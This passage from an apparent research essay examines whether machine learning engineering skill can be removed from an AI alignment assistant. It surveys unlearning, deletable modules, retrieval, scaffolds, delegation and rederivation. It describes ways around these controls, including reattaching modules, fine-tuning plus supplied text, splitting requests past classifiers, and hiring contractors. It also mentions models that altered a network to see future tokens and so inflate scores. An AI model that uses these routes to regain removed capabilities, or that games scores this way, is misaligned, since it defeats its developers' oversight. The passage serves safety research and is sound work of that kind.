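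A developer that keeps the module can restore the skill without any training. Roland and colleagues showed this by multiplying one module's output by a number t:

h_out = core(h) + t · E(h)

As t rose from 0 to 1, the model's predictions on that subject improved steadily until they matched an ordinary model's. For virology, the compute ratio reached about 0.98. Performance on general text did not change. Reattaching the module requires no data or expertise, so how long the skill stays missing depends on who holds the module.

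In the 800-million-weight model, each module has 49 million weights, about 6% as many as the full model. A developer could store the modules on separate, better-guarded machines and serve the public from the core alone. A thief who broke into the public servers would then have to retrain the core to recover the skill. This is stronger protection than the limit on Claude Fable 5, whose public version has the skill in its weights. However, much of GRAM's appeal is that a single deployment can switch modules on for approved customers. The modules must then be on the same servers as the core, where one theft could take both.

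If the developer publishes the weights, it can leave the module out, as Roland and colleagues suggest. Users would then be in the same position as with a filtered model. Restraining the developer itself is harder, because it would have to destroy every copy of the module or hand the only copy to an outside body. Even then, it could still use its other models.

Later training could also bring the skill back into the core. Roland and colleagues do not know whether instruction tuning or reinforcement learning would preserve the separation. For example, a developer might train the core on answers written by the version with the module attached. Both versions share a core, so this resembles the conditions in which Dubiński and colleagues found that unrelated text could transmit a skill.

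An AI model that does alignment research and learns from its own experiments would have a similar problem. With the module deleted, any engineering knowledge the model picked up would go into its core. The developer could try keeping the module attached during this training, so that the module absorbs the new knowledge, and deleting it afterwards. Nobody appears to have tested this.

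## Supplying the missing knowledge in the prompt or through search

Filtering and deletable modules can keep a subject out of a model's weights, but they don't stop the model from reading about it. A user can paste a chapter into the prompt, or the model can find one with a search tool. Neither method changes the weights, so it doesn't matter how much training the model would need to relearn the subject, and the user needs no training data, graphics processors or expertise in fine-tuning.

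### The argument from in-context learning

Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *UnUnlearning*, argued that unlearning alone can't control what a model can do, because of in-context learning. They divided knowledge into axioms, which are basic facts, and theorems, which a model can derive from them. In their example, anything with ears, eyes and a tail is a cat, a big striped cat is a tiger, and a big striped animal that gallops is a zebra. A developer can delete the concept of a tiger but has to leave "big" and "striped", because the model needs them for zebras. A user can then define a tiger in one sentence, and the model can reason about tigers again.

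They called this "ununlearning". If M is the original model, M̂ is the model after unlearning and X̂ is a set of forbidden questions, then with the right prompt

M̂(prompt + X̂) ≈ M(X̂)

Better unlearning would not prevent this. At best, it produces a model that knows no more about tigers than one that never saw a tiger in training, and the one-sentence definition supplies the missing knowledge to that model too. Shumailov and colleagues concluded that developers also have to filter a model's inputs and outputs.

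The paper makes a conceptual argument and reports no experiments. A tiger is also an easy case, because one sentence can define it. In machine learning engineering, Python, calculus and statistics are the equivalent of the stripes, but the definition would take many documents, and a model might not be able to use them all well.

### Filtered biology models with the text in front of them

O'Brien and colleagues tested this on the models they had trained without hazardous biology. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of 1,000 biology papers. Each question was meant to be one that an expert could answer without the abstract, and that a non-expert would find hard without the abstract but trivial with it. The models answered all 1,000 questions both "closed-book", with only the question, and "open-book", with the abstract in the prompt.

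When given the abstract, the filtered models did well, and so did the unfiltered one. Filtering had kept the facts out of the weights, but the models could still understand those facts when they read them.

The test was easy by design, since each abstract contained the answer. It shows that a model can find a fact in an abstract without having learned it before, but not that it could plan an experiment after reading about one. However, the models tested were small and had no instruction tuning, and the models of late 2026 can do far more with a document.

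Circuit breaking gave some protection. It trains low-rank adapters at several layers of a finished model, with one aim for each domain. Let h be the original model's activations on a piece of text and h′ the activations with the adapters attached. On text from the retain domain, training minimises the distance

‖h′ − h‖

so that the model goes on processing ordinary text as before. On text from the forget domain, training minimises

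max(0, cos(h′, h))

The cosine is 1 when the two sets of activations point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Pushing it to 0 disrupts the model's processing of the subject, whether the model is recalling a fact or reading it. As a result, filtered models with circuit breaking often failed to answer correctly even when the abstract was in the prompt.

O'Brien and colleagues then combined two attacks by fine-tuning the models and giving them the abstracts. No defence they tested withstood this combination, including filtering and circuit breaking together. This is probably because fine-tuning undoes the scrambling caused by circuit breaking, and filtering doesn't stop the model from then using the abstracts. Anyone who has a model's weights can carry out both attacks.

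### Unlearning that leaves reading intact

Circuit breaking would suit an alignment assistant badly because it has to read papers about how people train models. Peng, Afshar and colleagues (2025), in *Forget to Know, Remember to Use*, measured how much unlearning harms this kind of reading. They took models fine-tuned on facts about fictitious authors, made them unlearn some of the authors, and then asked about those authors with the relevant facts in the prompt.

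All six unlearning methods tested did some damage. RMU, gradient ascent and gradient difference brought the score of Gemma-2B, a small Google model, close to zero. When asked how one author used his native Kuwait in his writing, the model treated with RMU produced a string of repeated syllables, although the prompt contained the answer.

Peng and colleagues treated this as a fault to repair, because a company that has to delete a copyrighted chapter from a model may still want the model to summarise a copy that a customer supplies. They added a term to the unlearning loss that penalises the model for answering differently from the original model when the prompt contains the facts. For RMU, this raised the score on such prompts from below 0.05 to 0.99 out of 1 on Gemma-2B, and to 0.97 on the larger Qwen3-8B. Across the three methods they repaired, scores without the facts in the prompt changed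 by only 2 or 3 percentage points on average.

These were invented facts learned through fine-tuning, which are easier to unlearn than facts learned in pretraining. Still, the result suggests that a developer can largely choose whether an unlearned model can use supplied text. An alignment assistant that can't use text about training models can't follow much of the research it is meant to do, but if it can use such text, a user can restore the missing facts by pasting them in.

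### Tests with search tools and other models

In *Forgotten in Weights, Recovered by Tools*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) let unlearned models look up the missing information themselves. They made small Qwen models unlearn facts about public figures or the contents of the Harry Potter books. They used negative preference optimisation, which makes the forgotten answers less probable than in the original model. They then gave the models web search, Wikipedia and a local database on the subject. They scored the responses out of 100 by how much of the correct answer appeared in them.

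| Model | Public figures, no tools | Public figures, with tools | Harry Potter, no tools | Harry Potter, with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.2 | 86.7 | 37.9 | 43.3 |
| Unlearned | 28.3 | 86.0 | 9.7 | 29.8 |
| Unlearned, then trained not to look up the answers | – | 33.8 | – | 15.8 |

With tools, an unlearned model with 8 billion weights showed as much knowledge of the public figures as the original model did with the same tools. In an unlearned model with 4 billion weights, tools restored only part of the Harry Potter material.

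The last row shows Chen and colleagues' defence. They used reinforcement learning to train the unlearned model in simulated environments with search tools. A second model judged each attempt, rewarding refusals and uninformative replies, penalising searches for the forgotten answer, and giving the largest penalty to replies that revealed it. This lowered the public-figure score to 33.8 without harming the model's knowledge of neighbouring facts.

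The defence is a form of suppression, since the model can still reach the information and use it. In the 4-billion-weight model, the training only reduced the share of forbidden questions on which the model used a tool from 76.6% to 63.6%. Chen and colleagues assumed an attacker who chooses the prompts and tools but doesn't fine-tune the model. Someone who downloaded the weights could also fine-tune the model, which might well reverse the training.

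No one seems to have repeated these tests on a frontier model with a subject removed, but ordinary models give some indirect evidence. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 20.4% without tools on BrowseComp, a test of obscure facts, and gained 49.4 points with search. A current model can therefore find many facts it does not know. However, according to the same study, search scores also include cases in which a model already had a plausible answer and only had to confirm it. A model with no knowledge of engineering would have no such answer to check and might not know which terms to search for.

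Facts are also easier to look up than expertise. *Assessing Language Models for Scientific Applications* (2026) tested a smaller model, Gemma 4, and a larger one, GPT-5.4, on 250 questions about inertial confinement fusion. Literature search raised Gemma's average score from 34.7 to as much as 49.4, mainly by reducing serious errors and physics errors. GPT-5.4 scored 63.2 without search and hardly improved with it. Search closed about half the gap, and the rest probably reflects GPT-5.4's better reasoning as well as its deeper knowledge of physics. An alignment assistant built from a frontier model would have the reasoning and lack only the knowledge, so search might help it more than it helped Gemma.

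Having little stored knowledge can make a model better at using the text it is given. In *Knowledgeless Language Models*, Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026) pretrained small models on text in which placeholders replaced the names of people, places and organisations. The models could recall almost no facts, but after fine-tuning on each task, they used retrieved Wikipedia passages better than ordinary models given the same fine-tuning. On one set of trivia questions, the model trained on placeholders answered 63.4% correctly, compared with 52.8% for the ordinary model.

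That experiment removed names but kept the concepts that connect them. A model trained without machine learning text would lack concepts such as backpropagation, the procedure for calculating how the loss changes with each weight. The model might need to read a textbook before it could follow a research paper.

### What removal cannot prevent

*The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights* names two abilities that Roger thought developers could not reliably remove. The first is using permitted knowledge for a forbidden purpose. A model that can help students with practice hacking challenges can help criminals with the same techniques, and it often cannot distinguish the criminals from the students. The second is relearning removed information from the prompt or working it out again.

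An alignment assistant would have both abilities, because its work involves training small networks and reading about how others do it.

Roger replied that removal can still help for a time. Some information, such as virology, is so hard to rediscover that removing it would be useful even if nobody could follow the model's reasoning. A model could probably work out other information, such as the known classes of software vulnerability, given enough time to think. But it would have to do much of that thinking in writing, where a monitor could catch it, whereas a model that has memorised an attack can simply use it. Roger did not expect this protection to hold against a radically superintelligent AI.

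The reply works less well for machine learning engineering. A model can read a paper in seconds, much faster than it could rediscover what the paper says. Its written reasoning may show that it is learning to train networks, but that isn't suspicious in an assistant whose job is to study them. A monitor would have to judge what the knowledge was for, as Anthropic's classifiers for frontier development do. Monitoring should work better for parts of engineering that alignment research rarely needs, such as chip design, because an assistant that starts reading about them in the middle of an interpretability project is easy to notice.

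Removing the skill may not be worth the trouble if the developer still needs a reliable monitor to catch the model learning it from text, because the developer might use the same monitor on a model that still has the skill. Removal helps only to the extent that looking something up is easier to catch than remembering it, and in alignment research the difference is probably small.

In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues argued against worrying much about search, because anyone who can connect a model to a search tool can also use the tool themselves, so the model adds little. O'Brien withdrew that argument in *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform* (2026), saying it relied too heavily on the chatbots of the time. O'Brien knows how to code but still gets a great deal of help from Claude agents that automate experiments around the clock.

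A team that already knows how to train models would gain little from an AI model's knowledge of the subject, but it could gain a lot from thousands of hours of the model's labour. Having the model read a manual before each job would take a little more time and computation. O'Brien now thinks filtering alone is insufficient for models with public weights and expects it to weaken as models improve. A robust defence would have to stop a model from reasoning about the subject when it reads about it, which O'Brien thinks needs new science rather than larger versions of known techniques.

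### An example from interpretability

Suppose a developer asks an assistant without engineering knowledge to test a new kind of sparse autoencoder. This is a small network that breaks a language model's activations down into a large number of features, only a few of which are active at once. Given activations h, a standard version computes

f = ReLU(W₁h + b₁)

ĥ = W₂f + b₂

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, f is the list of features and ĥ is an attempt to rebuild h from them. Training adjusts W₁, W₂, b₁ and b₂ to minimise

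‖h − ĥ‖² + λ · (sum of the features)

The first term makes the reconstruction accurate, and the second keeps most features at zero. To find out whether the new design is better, the assistant has to train both versions on the same activations and compare them. The task is ordinary alignment research, but also a small machine learning engineering project.

The assistant would begin by reading. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, has a long section on sparse autoencoders that covers the main variants, their known failures and practical recommendations. Its code notebooks reproduce key findings. The paper that introduced the new design would normally give the optimiser, learning rate and batch size, and its code would include a training loop.

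This reading supplies most of the facts, syntax and recipes that the developer removed. The assistant can copy library calls from a notebook and settings from the paper. Since it is still a good programmer, it could probably adapt the code to the new design without much trouble. It could also reuse much of the training loop for a small language model by changing the network, the data and the loss.

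Debugging is harder to learn this way. Suppose that after an hour of training, 90% of the features never activate. The survey describes this failure, known as dead features, so the assistant would recognise it and could try the standard remedies. But the cause might be a line in its own script that scales the activations twice, which no paper would mention. The assistant would then have to check the numbers at each step, as it could with any faulty program, but it might take longer to suspect the scaling because it hasn't learned what a normal training run looks like.

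Reading helps least with judgement. Suppose the new design reconstructs activations 3% more accurately. The survey covers how features can change with the random starting weights, so the assistant has reason to repeat the experiment. It still has to decide how many repetitions are worth the computing time, whether the standard version's settings were chosen as carefully, and whether the gain would hold on a larger model. Papers contain general advice on these questions, but applying it to a new case takes judgement that the assistant would have to get elsewhere.

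This division is a prediction, because nobody appears to have given such a task to a model trained without machine learning text. The open-book biology questions tested only the part that a model can most easily get from reading.

### Restricting what the assistant reads

The obvious remedy is to keep engineering text away from the assistant, which is possible only while the developer controls the service.

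A developer could give the assistant a closed library of approved documents, but deciding what to approve would be hard. *Deep Ignorance* is clearly safety research, and an assistant working on removal would need to read it. But it also describes how O'Brien and colleagues pretrained their models, including the architecture, the two stages of training data, the training settings and a calculation of how efficiently the processors ran. Its bibliography includes Stas Bekman's *Machine Learning Engineering Open Book*, which is free online, so an assistant that could follow references could reach a textbook on the skill its developer had removed.

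Cutting the training details out of each paper would keep more of the literature available, but reviewers often need those details. An assistant that can't see the learning rates in the autoencoder paper can't reproduce the result or tell whether the researchers gave the older design a fair test. Checking other people's experiments is one of the more useful things an alignment assistant could do, and this restriction would take away much of that ability.

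Another option is to let the assistant search freely and run a classifier over what it reads, as Anthropic does with files and search results for Opus 5. Shumailov and colleagues expected such filters to have limits, because whether a passage is harmful depends on its context and a user can split a forbidden request into harmless pieces. Refusals can also show a user which pieces matter.

O'Brien's experience with Claude Fable gives some idea of how much safeguards can hinder research. In safety research that involved pretraining models, Fable's safeguards did not interfere with running and monitoring the training, but they flagged ambitious infrastructure work, especially the analysis of GPU profiling traces, which record how a graphics processor spends its time. O'Brien did not yet know how much the fallback to Opus would matter, but this was the first time the safeguards seemed likely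 to affect the research materially. A classifier meant to cover all machine learning engineering would also have to flag the training runs and most of the autoencoder example.

O'Brien and colleagues suggested pairing a filtered model with a database of the missing knowledge that only trusted users can access. This is simpler than maintaining a second model or a detachable module, and the developer can withdraw access at any time. It suits biology better than engineering, because untrusted users could copy the same engineering material from public websites into their prompts unless a filter also checked those prompts.

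Restricting only documents about very large training runs, such as those on how to divide a model among thousands of processors, would hinder research the least. Most interpretability work doesn't need these documents, although research on pretraining sometimes does. The assistant could still read everything it needed to train a small model, and much of that knowledge also applies to large ones.

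## Tools, other models and people as substitutes for the skill

An alignment assistant without machine learning engineering skill might still get engineering work done by using software that already contains part of the skill, or by handing the work to a model or a person who has it. A relearning test would not show how much the assistant can achieve this way, because the skill would be missing from its weights.

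### Models made ignorant of two machine learning subjects

*The Value of Not Knowing* (D'Ambrosio, Albalak and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest experiment to date, though its purpose was different. The researchers tested whether ignorance of a subject can make a model more creative, as newcomers to a science sometimes are. They made small models ignorant of a subject and asked them for ideas about it. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a much stronger model, then acted as a "mentor" and developed each idea into a proposal.

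The four subjects were backpropagation, neuroevolution, dental hygiene and vaccination. The first two belong to machine learning. Neuroevolution searches for good neural networks by creating many, keeping the best and varying them.

The researchers produced the ignorance in two ways. They trained models with 1 billion weights from scratch, after deleting every document that contained certain terms. Training from scratch was too expensive for models with 7 billion weights, so they started from Olmo 3, an open model whose pretraining data had covered all four subjects. They fine-tuned it on filtered conversations for two or three more passes than usual, until its score on the subject fell below a threshold. This relies on catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of a network to lose what it is no longer trained on. Standard unlearning methods had produced incoherent answers or refusals. The larger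 models still mentioned familiar items from the subjects they were meant to forget, so the fine-tuning probably suppressed much of the knowledge without removing it.

The gap in the model's knowledge was also narrow. The filter for backpropagation had ten English terms, such as "backprop" and "reverse-mode autodiff", and would have let through most text about learning rates or overfitting. One answer from the model that was meant to lack knowledge of backpropagation recommended regularisation and dropout, two standard techniques for training networks. An assistant without engineering skill would lack far more than this model did.

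Each model answered three questions about its subject, repeating each question 32 times. One question on backpropagation was how to calculate the sensitivity of a network's output to changes in its early layers, which is the problem backpropagation solves. Another AI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, scored the ideas and the finished proposals for novelty, utility and feasibility. The researchers compared these scores with those of ordinary models of the same size, some of which they had told to feign ignorance.

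On neuroevolution, the 1-billion-weight models all gave generic advice and their scores did not differ significantly, partly because even the ordinary model knew little about the subject. At 7 billion weights, the ignorant model's ideas were more novel, and the proposals Gemini built on them were more novel and more useful. Nautilus magazine's report that the approach failed on neuroevolution is true only of the smaller model. The researchers tested backpropagation only at 7 billion weights, where the ignorant model's ideas differed from the ordinary model's but ignorance brought no significant gain in any score.

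Results were stronger on the everyday subjects. For dental hygiene, ignorant models of both sizes had more novel ideas, including a "tongue stone" that cleans the teeth as the tongue pushes it around. The 7-billion-weight model also did better on vaccination. But inventing a new kind of toothbrush takes little technical knowledge, so these results are a poor guide to engineering.

It is also unclear how much the ignorant models contributed to the proposals. One idea for neuroevolution, which seems to have been about buildings, was to bring "architectural design" into harmony with the natural frequencies of the universe. Gemini turned it into a scheme for evolving networks of coupled oscillators, and so supplied all of the machine learning.

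D'Ambrosio and colleagues found that strong mentors tended to replace an unconventional idea with a more conventional one of their own, so they told Gemini to stay faithful to the original and had the judge score how well it did so. An alignment assistant that passed its ideas to a stronger engineering model could have the same problem. The stronger model would complete the work, but the work might no longer test what the assistant had proposed, and the assistant might not know enough to notice.

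In the experiment, an AI model rated ideas for novelty and usefulness. Nobody implemented the proposals, and the ignorant models did not write, run or repair any training code. The result is modest evidence that a model can contribute ideas to a subject it has little knowledge of, but it is not evidence that the model can do the engineering.

### Skill built into a scaffold

An engineer can write part of the skill into software once, and any model can then use it. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy did this in March 2026 with *autoresearch*, a small public project that lets an AI agent improve a language model overnight. The agent starts with a complete, working training program, which is about 630 lines long according to Karpathy's announcement (quoted in Garry's List's *Karpathy Just Turned One GPU Into a Research Lab*).

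Only three files matter. The agent edits the file that defines the network, the optimiser and the training loop. It may not change the second file, which prepares the data and measures the result. A person writes the third, which gives the agent instructions in plain English. The agent then repeats a simple cycle:

1. It changes the training code.
2. It trains the model for exactly five minutes on one graphics processor.
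3. It reads the score from the fixed measurement code.
4. It keeps the change if the score has improved and discards it otherwise.

This allows about 12 experiments an hour, or 100 in a night.

The score is the number of bits that the trained model would need, on average, to encode each byte of text it has not seen:

bits per byte = −(1/B) · Σ log₂ p(token)

Here B is the length of the text in bytes, and p is the probability the model assigned to each correct token. A lower score is better. Counting bytes keeps the comparison fair if the agent changes how the model divides text into tokens.

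An assistant using this scaffold would need much less of the skill. The training loop supplies the central procedure, and the starting settings include many facts an engineer would otherwise have to know. The fixed running time makes experiments comparable, and the keep-or-discard rule determines which changes worked. The agent still has to think of a change and write valid code, but a bad idea wastes only five minutes.

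The rule is a crude substitute for judgement, however. Suppose an agent tries 100 changes that have no effect, and the score varies slightly by chance. The best of the 100 will typically score about 2.5 standard deviations better than average, and the agent, following the rule, will keep it. An experienced engineer would repeat the run before believing a small gain, and would also ask whether an improvement seen after five minutes of training would last through a run of several weeks.

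### How much knowledge the scaffold replaces

*Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues, 2026) uses Karpathy's program to compare language models with search methods that use no knowledge of machine learning. Each method searched for better values for 14 settings in the code, such as the number of layers, the batch size and several learning rates.

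One of these methods, CMA-ES, treats the settings as a list of numbers x and draws new values from a bell-shaped distribution:

x ~ N(μ, σ²C)

The mean μ of the distribution is the method's current best guess at the settings, σ controls how far from μ it samples, and the matrix C records which settings it should change together. As results come in, the method moves the distribution towards the settings that scored well, and it could do the same for the settings of a chemical plant.

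Every method had 24 hours of training time and three attempts, starting from a score of about 0.991. Some language models could choose only the 14 settings, while others could rewrite the training code.

| Method | Average best score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Random choice of settings | 0.9873 |
| CMA-ES | 0.9785 |
| TPE, another classical method | 0.9768 |
| Qwen3.5 27B choosing settings | 0.9904 |
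| Qwen3.5 0.8B rewriting code | 0.9910 |
| Qwen3.5 27B rewriting code | 0.9814 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 rewriting code | 0.9770 |
| CMA-ES advised by Qwen3.5 0.8B | 0.9766 |
| CMA-ES advised by Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.9739 |

TPE did as well as Claude Opus 4.6, since the difference between them is much smaller than the variation between attempts. The smallest Qwen model gained nothing by rewriting code. It did well as an adviser to CMA-ES, but the results of CMA-ES varied so much between attempts that the model's contribution is uncertain.

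Stronger language models now exist and would probably do better in this comparison. The classical results matter more here because they show what a search can achieve without any knowledge of machine learning. An assistant with good general programming and mathematics skills could set up such a search, and a developer would have little reason to remove its knowledge of CMA-ES, which is a general numerical method.

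People still supplied the working program and the range of values for each setting, which Ferreira and colleagues acknowledge took some expertise. The language model's knowledge also helped in some trials. In one, CMA-ES proposed batch sizes of 61 and 133,143. The language model changed them to 64 and 131,072, powers of two that suit the hardware, and made every layer attend only to nearby text, which saves memory. This gave the best score so far in that attempt. Over the whole attempt, the model made 32% of the proposals but only 25% of the improvements.

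Knowledge seems to matter more when the search covers different designs rather than settings. *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning* (Li, 2026) analysed 10,469 experiments in which Claude Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro designed systems to detect collisions in dashcam videos. The choice of architecture accounted for 94% of the variation in performance. After 50 experiments, the language models reached a score of 0.985, compared with 0.965 for random search.

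The evidence comes mainly from one task, and Li elsewhere gives the best design's score as 0.9245, which is hard to reconcile with those figures. Random search also found the most important component, a particular video model, because it was one of only six options on the menu. A scaffold can therefore also provide expertise through a well-chosen menu.

Debugging is harder to build into a scaffold. Li attributes most of the improvement over the full 27 days to fixes for four infrastructure bugs, not to better designs. A search method cannot find such a bug because it treats every score as correct. The scaffold sent failed runs to a language model for repair, and 52 of 64 attempts worked the first time. But unlike a crash, which comes with an error message, a bug that only lowers the score may give no sign that anything is wrong.

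A developer that removes the skill from a model cannot also remove it from a scaffold like this once the scaffold is public. However, Autoresearch runs only small experiments on one graphics processor. It has no code for distributing training across many processors, so it would not replace the knowledge needed for the largest training runs.

### Small models that direct stronger ones

An assistant can avoid more of the engineering by delegating it. Several experiments have tested whether a weak model can manage stronger ones, but none removed a particular skill from the managing model.

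In *ToolOrchestra*, Su, Diao and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-weight model at NVIDIA to solve problems by calling search engines, code interpreters and other language models, including GPT-5. One test was Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions from many subjects. The table shows the percentage of questions answered correctly with each model managing the tools.

| Manager | With search and code only | With other models as well |
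|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 4.7 | 30.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 19.8 | 34.6 |
| GPT-5 | 35.1 | 21.2 |
| Orchestrator-8B (Qwen3-8B after training) | – | 37.1 |

Qwen3-8B could answer almost none of the questions on its own. When it could delegate, its score rose more than sixfold without any training in management, largely because it passed so many questions to GPT-5. Training added a smaller improvement and cut the cost by about two-thirds. GPT-5 did worse as a manager than alone because it kept delegating to the weaker GPT-5-mini.

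The workers also limited what the manager could achieve. When Su and colleagues replaced them with a set that did not include GPT-5, the trained manager's score fell to 22.0.

A manager can write instructions for other models as well as choose among them. In *Learning to Orchestrate Agents in Natural Language with the Conductor*, Nielsen, Cetin and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-weight model to write a plan of up to five steps. Each step names a worker, gives it an instruction, and specifies which earlier answers it may see. For a programming problem about counting certain parts of a list, the manager assigned one model to devise an efficient algorithm and another to write it in Python. The system scored 83.9% on a coding benchmark, against 82.9% for GPT-5, its best worker, and 87.5% on graduate-level science questions, against 84.8% for the best worker.

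These gains over the best worker are small, but the manager did not lower the workers' performance even though it was much weaker than they were. An alignment assistant would be better placed to manage, because it would be a frontier model with one gap in its knowledge. It should be able to plan, write clear instructions and understand most of what it got back.

Delegating reliably takes ability or training. *The Harness Effect* (2026) tested six general-purpose models in a scaffold that let them hand tasks to sub-agents. Only the two strongest, with scores of 0.86 and 0.85, delegated reliably enough to be useful, while the fast, cheap models scored between 0.42 and 0.45. Removing engineering skill would probably leave this ability intact, since delegating draws on general planning and communication.

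### Handing over the engineering itself

*Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (Si, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a setup closer to an assistant that delegates machine learning work. One model proposed an improvement in ordinary language, and another wrote the code for it. Software then ran the experiment on a cluster and returned the score. The two tasks were to improve a method for teaching a small model mathematics and to train a small language model faster.

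When GPT-5 did the coding for other models, between 42% and 78% of their ideas led to a completed experiment. One of those models, the open-weight Qwen3-235B, proposed 50 changes to the mathematics method, and the best raised accuracy from 48.0% to 50.2%. Its best idea for pretraining also beat the starting program.

On the mathematics task, however, 84% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's ideas ran when it wrote the code itself, compared with 42% when GPT-5 wrote it. GPT-5 may have misunderstood the ideas, or it may have been worse at this kind of coding, since it also completed fewer of its own ideas than the Claude models did of theirs.

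Repeated attempts helped more. In a longer search, each model received the scores from earlier rounds, proposed new ideas and wrote its own code. Within ten rounds, the best result on mathematics was 69.4%, slightly above the 68.8% scored by the best student in a Stanford course with the same assignment. The search also cut the time needed for pretraining from 35.9 minutes to 19.7, but the best human solution took 2.1 minutes.

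These models date from 2025, so current ones could probably do considerably more. But every model that proposed ideas already had extensive knowledge of machine learning. The experiment shows that one model can propose an experiment and another can carry it out. It doesn't show how good the proposals would be if the first model had no training in the subject.

### Judging work one cannot do

A manager also has to recognise good work. The small managers described above learned from problems with known answers and were rewarded when the final answer was right. In *Weak-for-Strong*, Nie, Feng and colleagues (2025) gave their 7-billion-parameter manager more help. It wrote programs that called a stronger model, and after each of ten rounds it received the program's accuracy and examples of the program's mistakes. The manager learned to get better work out of the stronger model, but it did not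 have to recognise good work without an answer key.

Engineering work often has a score, which helps a manager that can't follow the details, but a worker can improve the score without doing the job. While Si and colleagues were developing their pretraining task, models changed the network several times so that it could see future tokens. Such a network gets an excellent score without having learned to predict the next token.

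Testing on new text, the usual precaution, would not expose this error, because the network could see the next token there too. The researchers stopped it by freezing the measurement settings and making the network predict one token at a time. An assistant that had never studied language models might suspect a result that looked too good, and a second engineering model might find the cause. But two models with similar training can make the same mistake, and if they disagreed, the assistant would have little basis for choosing between them.

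The assistant could catch some errors with general scientific judgment. In the comparison of two sparse autoencoders, suppose the worker spends two days tuning the new design but runs the old one with its default settings. The new design wins by 3%, the code has no bugs and every reported number is correct. A good scientist from another field would ask whether the worker had tuned both designs equally, so the assistant could catch this. It would have more trouble telling whether the worker had searched a sensible range of learning rates.

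People with the skill can also be poor judges of untested ideas. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025), 43 researchers each carried out a language-processing research idea from a human expert or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Experts had scored the ideas beforehand, and other experts scored the finished projects. On a ten-point scale, the average overall score fell by 1.98 points for the AI ideas and by 0.63 for the human ones. On most measures, the scores before and after were only weakly correlated.

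Claude 3.5 Sonnet is an old model, so the fall in its scores is weak evidence about the ideas of current models. The weak correlation is probably less outdated, because it concerns human judgement. It also makes the ratings in *The Value of Not Knowing* less convincing, since the judge scored those ideas before anyone had tried them. An assistant without engineering skill may therefore be only slightly worse at choosing among untested ideas, but have a larger disadvantage in judging whether an experiment was sound.

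### Directing people

The same study is the closest example of people doing the engineering for a model. Participants spent an average of 103 hours on each project and were paid $20 an hour plus a $600 bonus, or about $2,660 per project before computing costs. They could adjust the details of an experiment but not the central method. Reviewers found the code equally good whether the idea came from a human or an AI.

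Claude only wrote the idea. The Stanford team recruited and paid the participants and checked their changes. A current agent could plausibly do much of this itself by advertising for contractors, dividing a project into ordinary programming jobs, checking progress every day and combining the results. Many machine learning engineers work for hire, so an agent with money and internet access could hire people who have the skill its developer removed.

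One reply is that the skill was already available, since anyone who could pay for those contractors could have hired them without the model. The model adds only planning and persistence. Hiring also does not create more engineers. Much of the worry about AI research skill is that a developer could run thousands of copies of a skilled model at once, and an assistant that depends on people cannot expand the workforce that way.

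This reply is strong when the concern is a user who wants to build a more powerful AI, but weaker when the concern is the model itself. If an agent pursues a goal that its developer never intended, it doesn't matter that someone else could have hired the same people. A scattered group of contractors may also lack the planning and persistence that the agent could provide. Removing the skill would still slow such an agent down and force it to leave evidence, such as contracts, payments and employees who might ask what the work is for.

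Delegating to another model has fewer of these drawbacks for whoever wants the work done. A model is cheap and available at any hour, and the user can run many copies. Models with the skill are also easy to find. The 27-billion-weight Qwen model that improved Karpathy's training program has public weights, so anyone with suitable hardware can run it without a developer's safeguards. A stronger model behind a commercial service may have limits like those on Claude Fable 5, but an assistant could ask it for one small repair at a time without explaining the larger project.

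### Delegation in ordinary alignment work

An alignment assistant without engineering skill has to leave its experiments to someone else, so a developer cannot simply forbid delegation and can only decide who receives the assistant's requests.

If human engineers receive them, the developer keeps much of the protection, but research slows to the pace of human work. The automated researchers that Anthropic described in August can train a model for 30 minutes, read the result and try again. An assistant that had to wait weeks for each project would lose most of the speed that makes automated research attractive.

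If a second AI model receives the requests, the research can stay fast, but the two models together have the skill that the developer removed from one of them. The main remaining benefit is that every experiment begins with a written request. The developer can log these requests, limit their number and size, and refuse any for large training runs. It could also withhold the assistant's wider plans from the engineering model, but without the purpose of an experiment, that model is more likely to build the wrong one.

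## How much of the skill can be rebuilt from what alignment research needs

Even without a textbook or anyone to delegate to, an assistant could try to work out the missing skill itself. Alignment research requires it to keep programming, mathematics and experimental method, and people invented machine learning with much the same abilities. Siddiqui and colleagues mention such rederivation in *Position* as a problem for data filtering in general. For machine learning engineering, it could make removal self-defeating, because the assistant would keep the abilities it needs to recover what the developer deleted.

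How much of the skill can be rebuilt depends on how much of it follows from mathematics, and on whether the assistant can discover the rest through experiments it runs as part of its job.

### What follows from mathematics

Interpretability researchers often use a linear probe, a simple classifier that tests whether a model's activations reveal something, such as whether a statement is true. Given activations h, the probe computes a probability

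p = σ(w·h + b)

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. This is logistic regression, a standard statistical method that is much older than language models. If the correct answer y is 1 or 0, the probe learns by repeating

w ← w − η(p − y)h

where η is the learning rate (b has a similar update).

A neural network with one hidden layer is the same probe with more weights underneath. The activations h become g(Vx), where x is the input, V holds the new weights, and g is a simple function such as replacing negative numbers with zero. The chain rule of calculus then shows how the loss changes with V:

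(p − y) · [w ∘ g′(Vx)] xᵀ

where ∘ multiplies two lists element by element. Applying the same step to further layers is backpropagation. A model that keeps calculus and logistic regression is therefore a few lines of algebra away from the central procedure of the skill its developer removed.

Some debugging knowledge also follows from mathematics. A mathematician who had never seen a training run fail could work out that too high a learning rate makes the loss climb. Near its lowest point, the loss along one direction is roughly ½cu², where u is the signed distance from that point and c measures how sharply the loss curves. Each training step multiplies u by (1 − ηc), where η is the learning rate. If c is 10, a learning rate of 0.05 halves u at every step. A rate of 0.25 multiplies u by −1.5, so each step overshoots further than the last and the loss increases.

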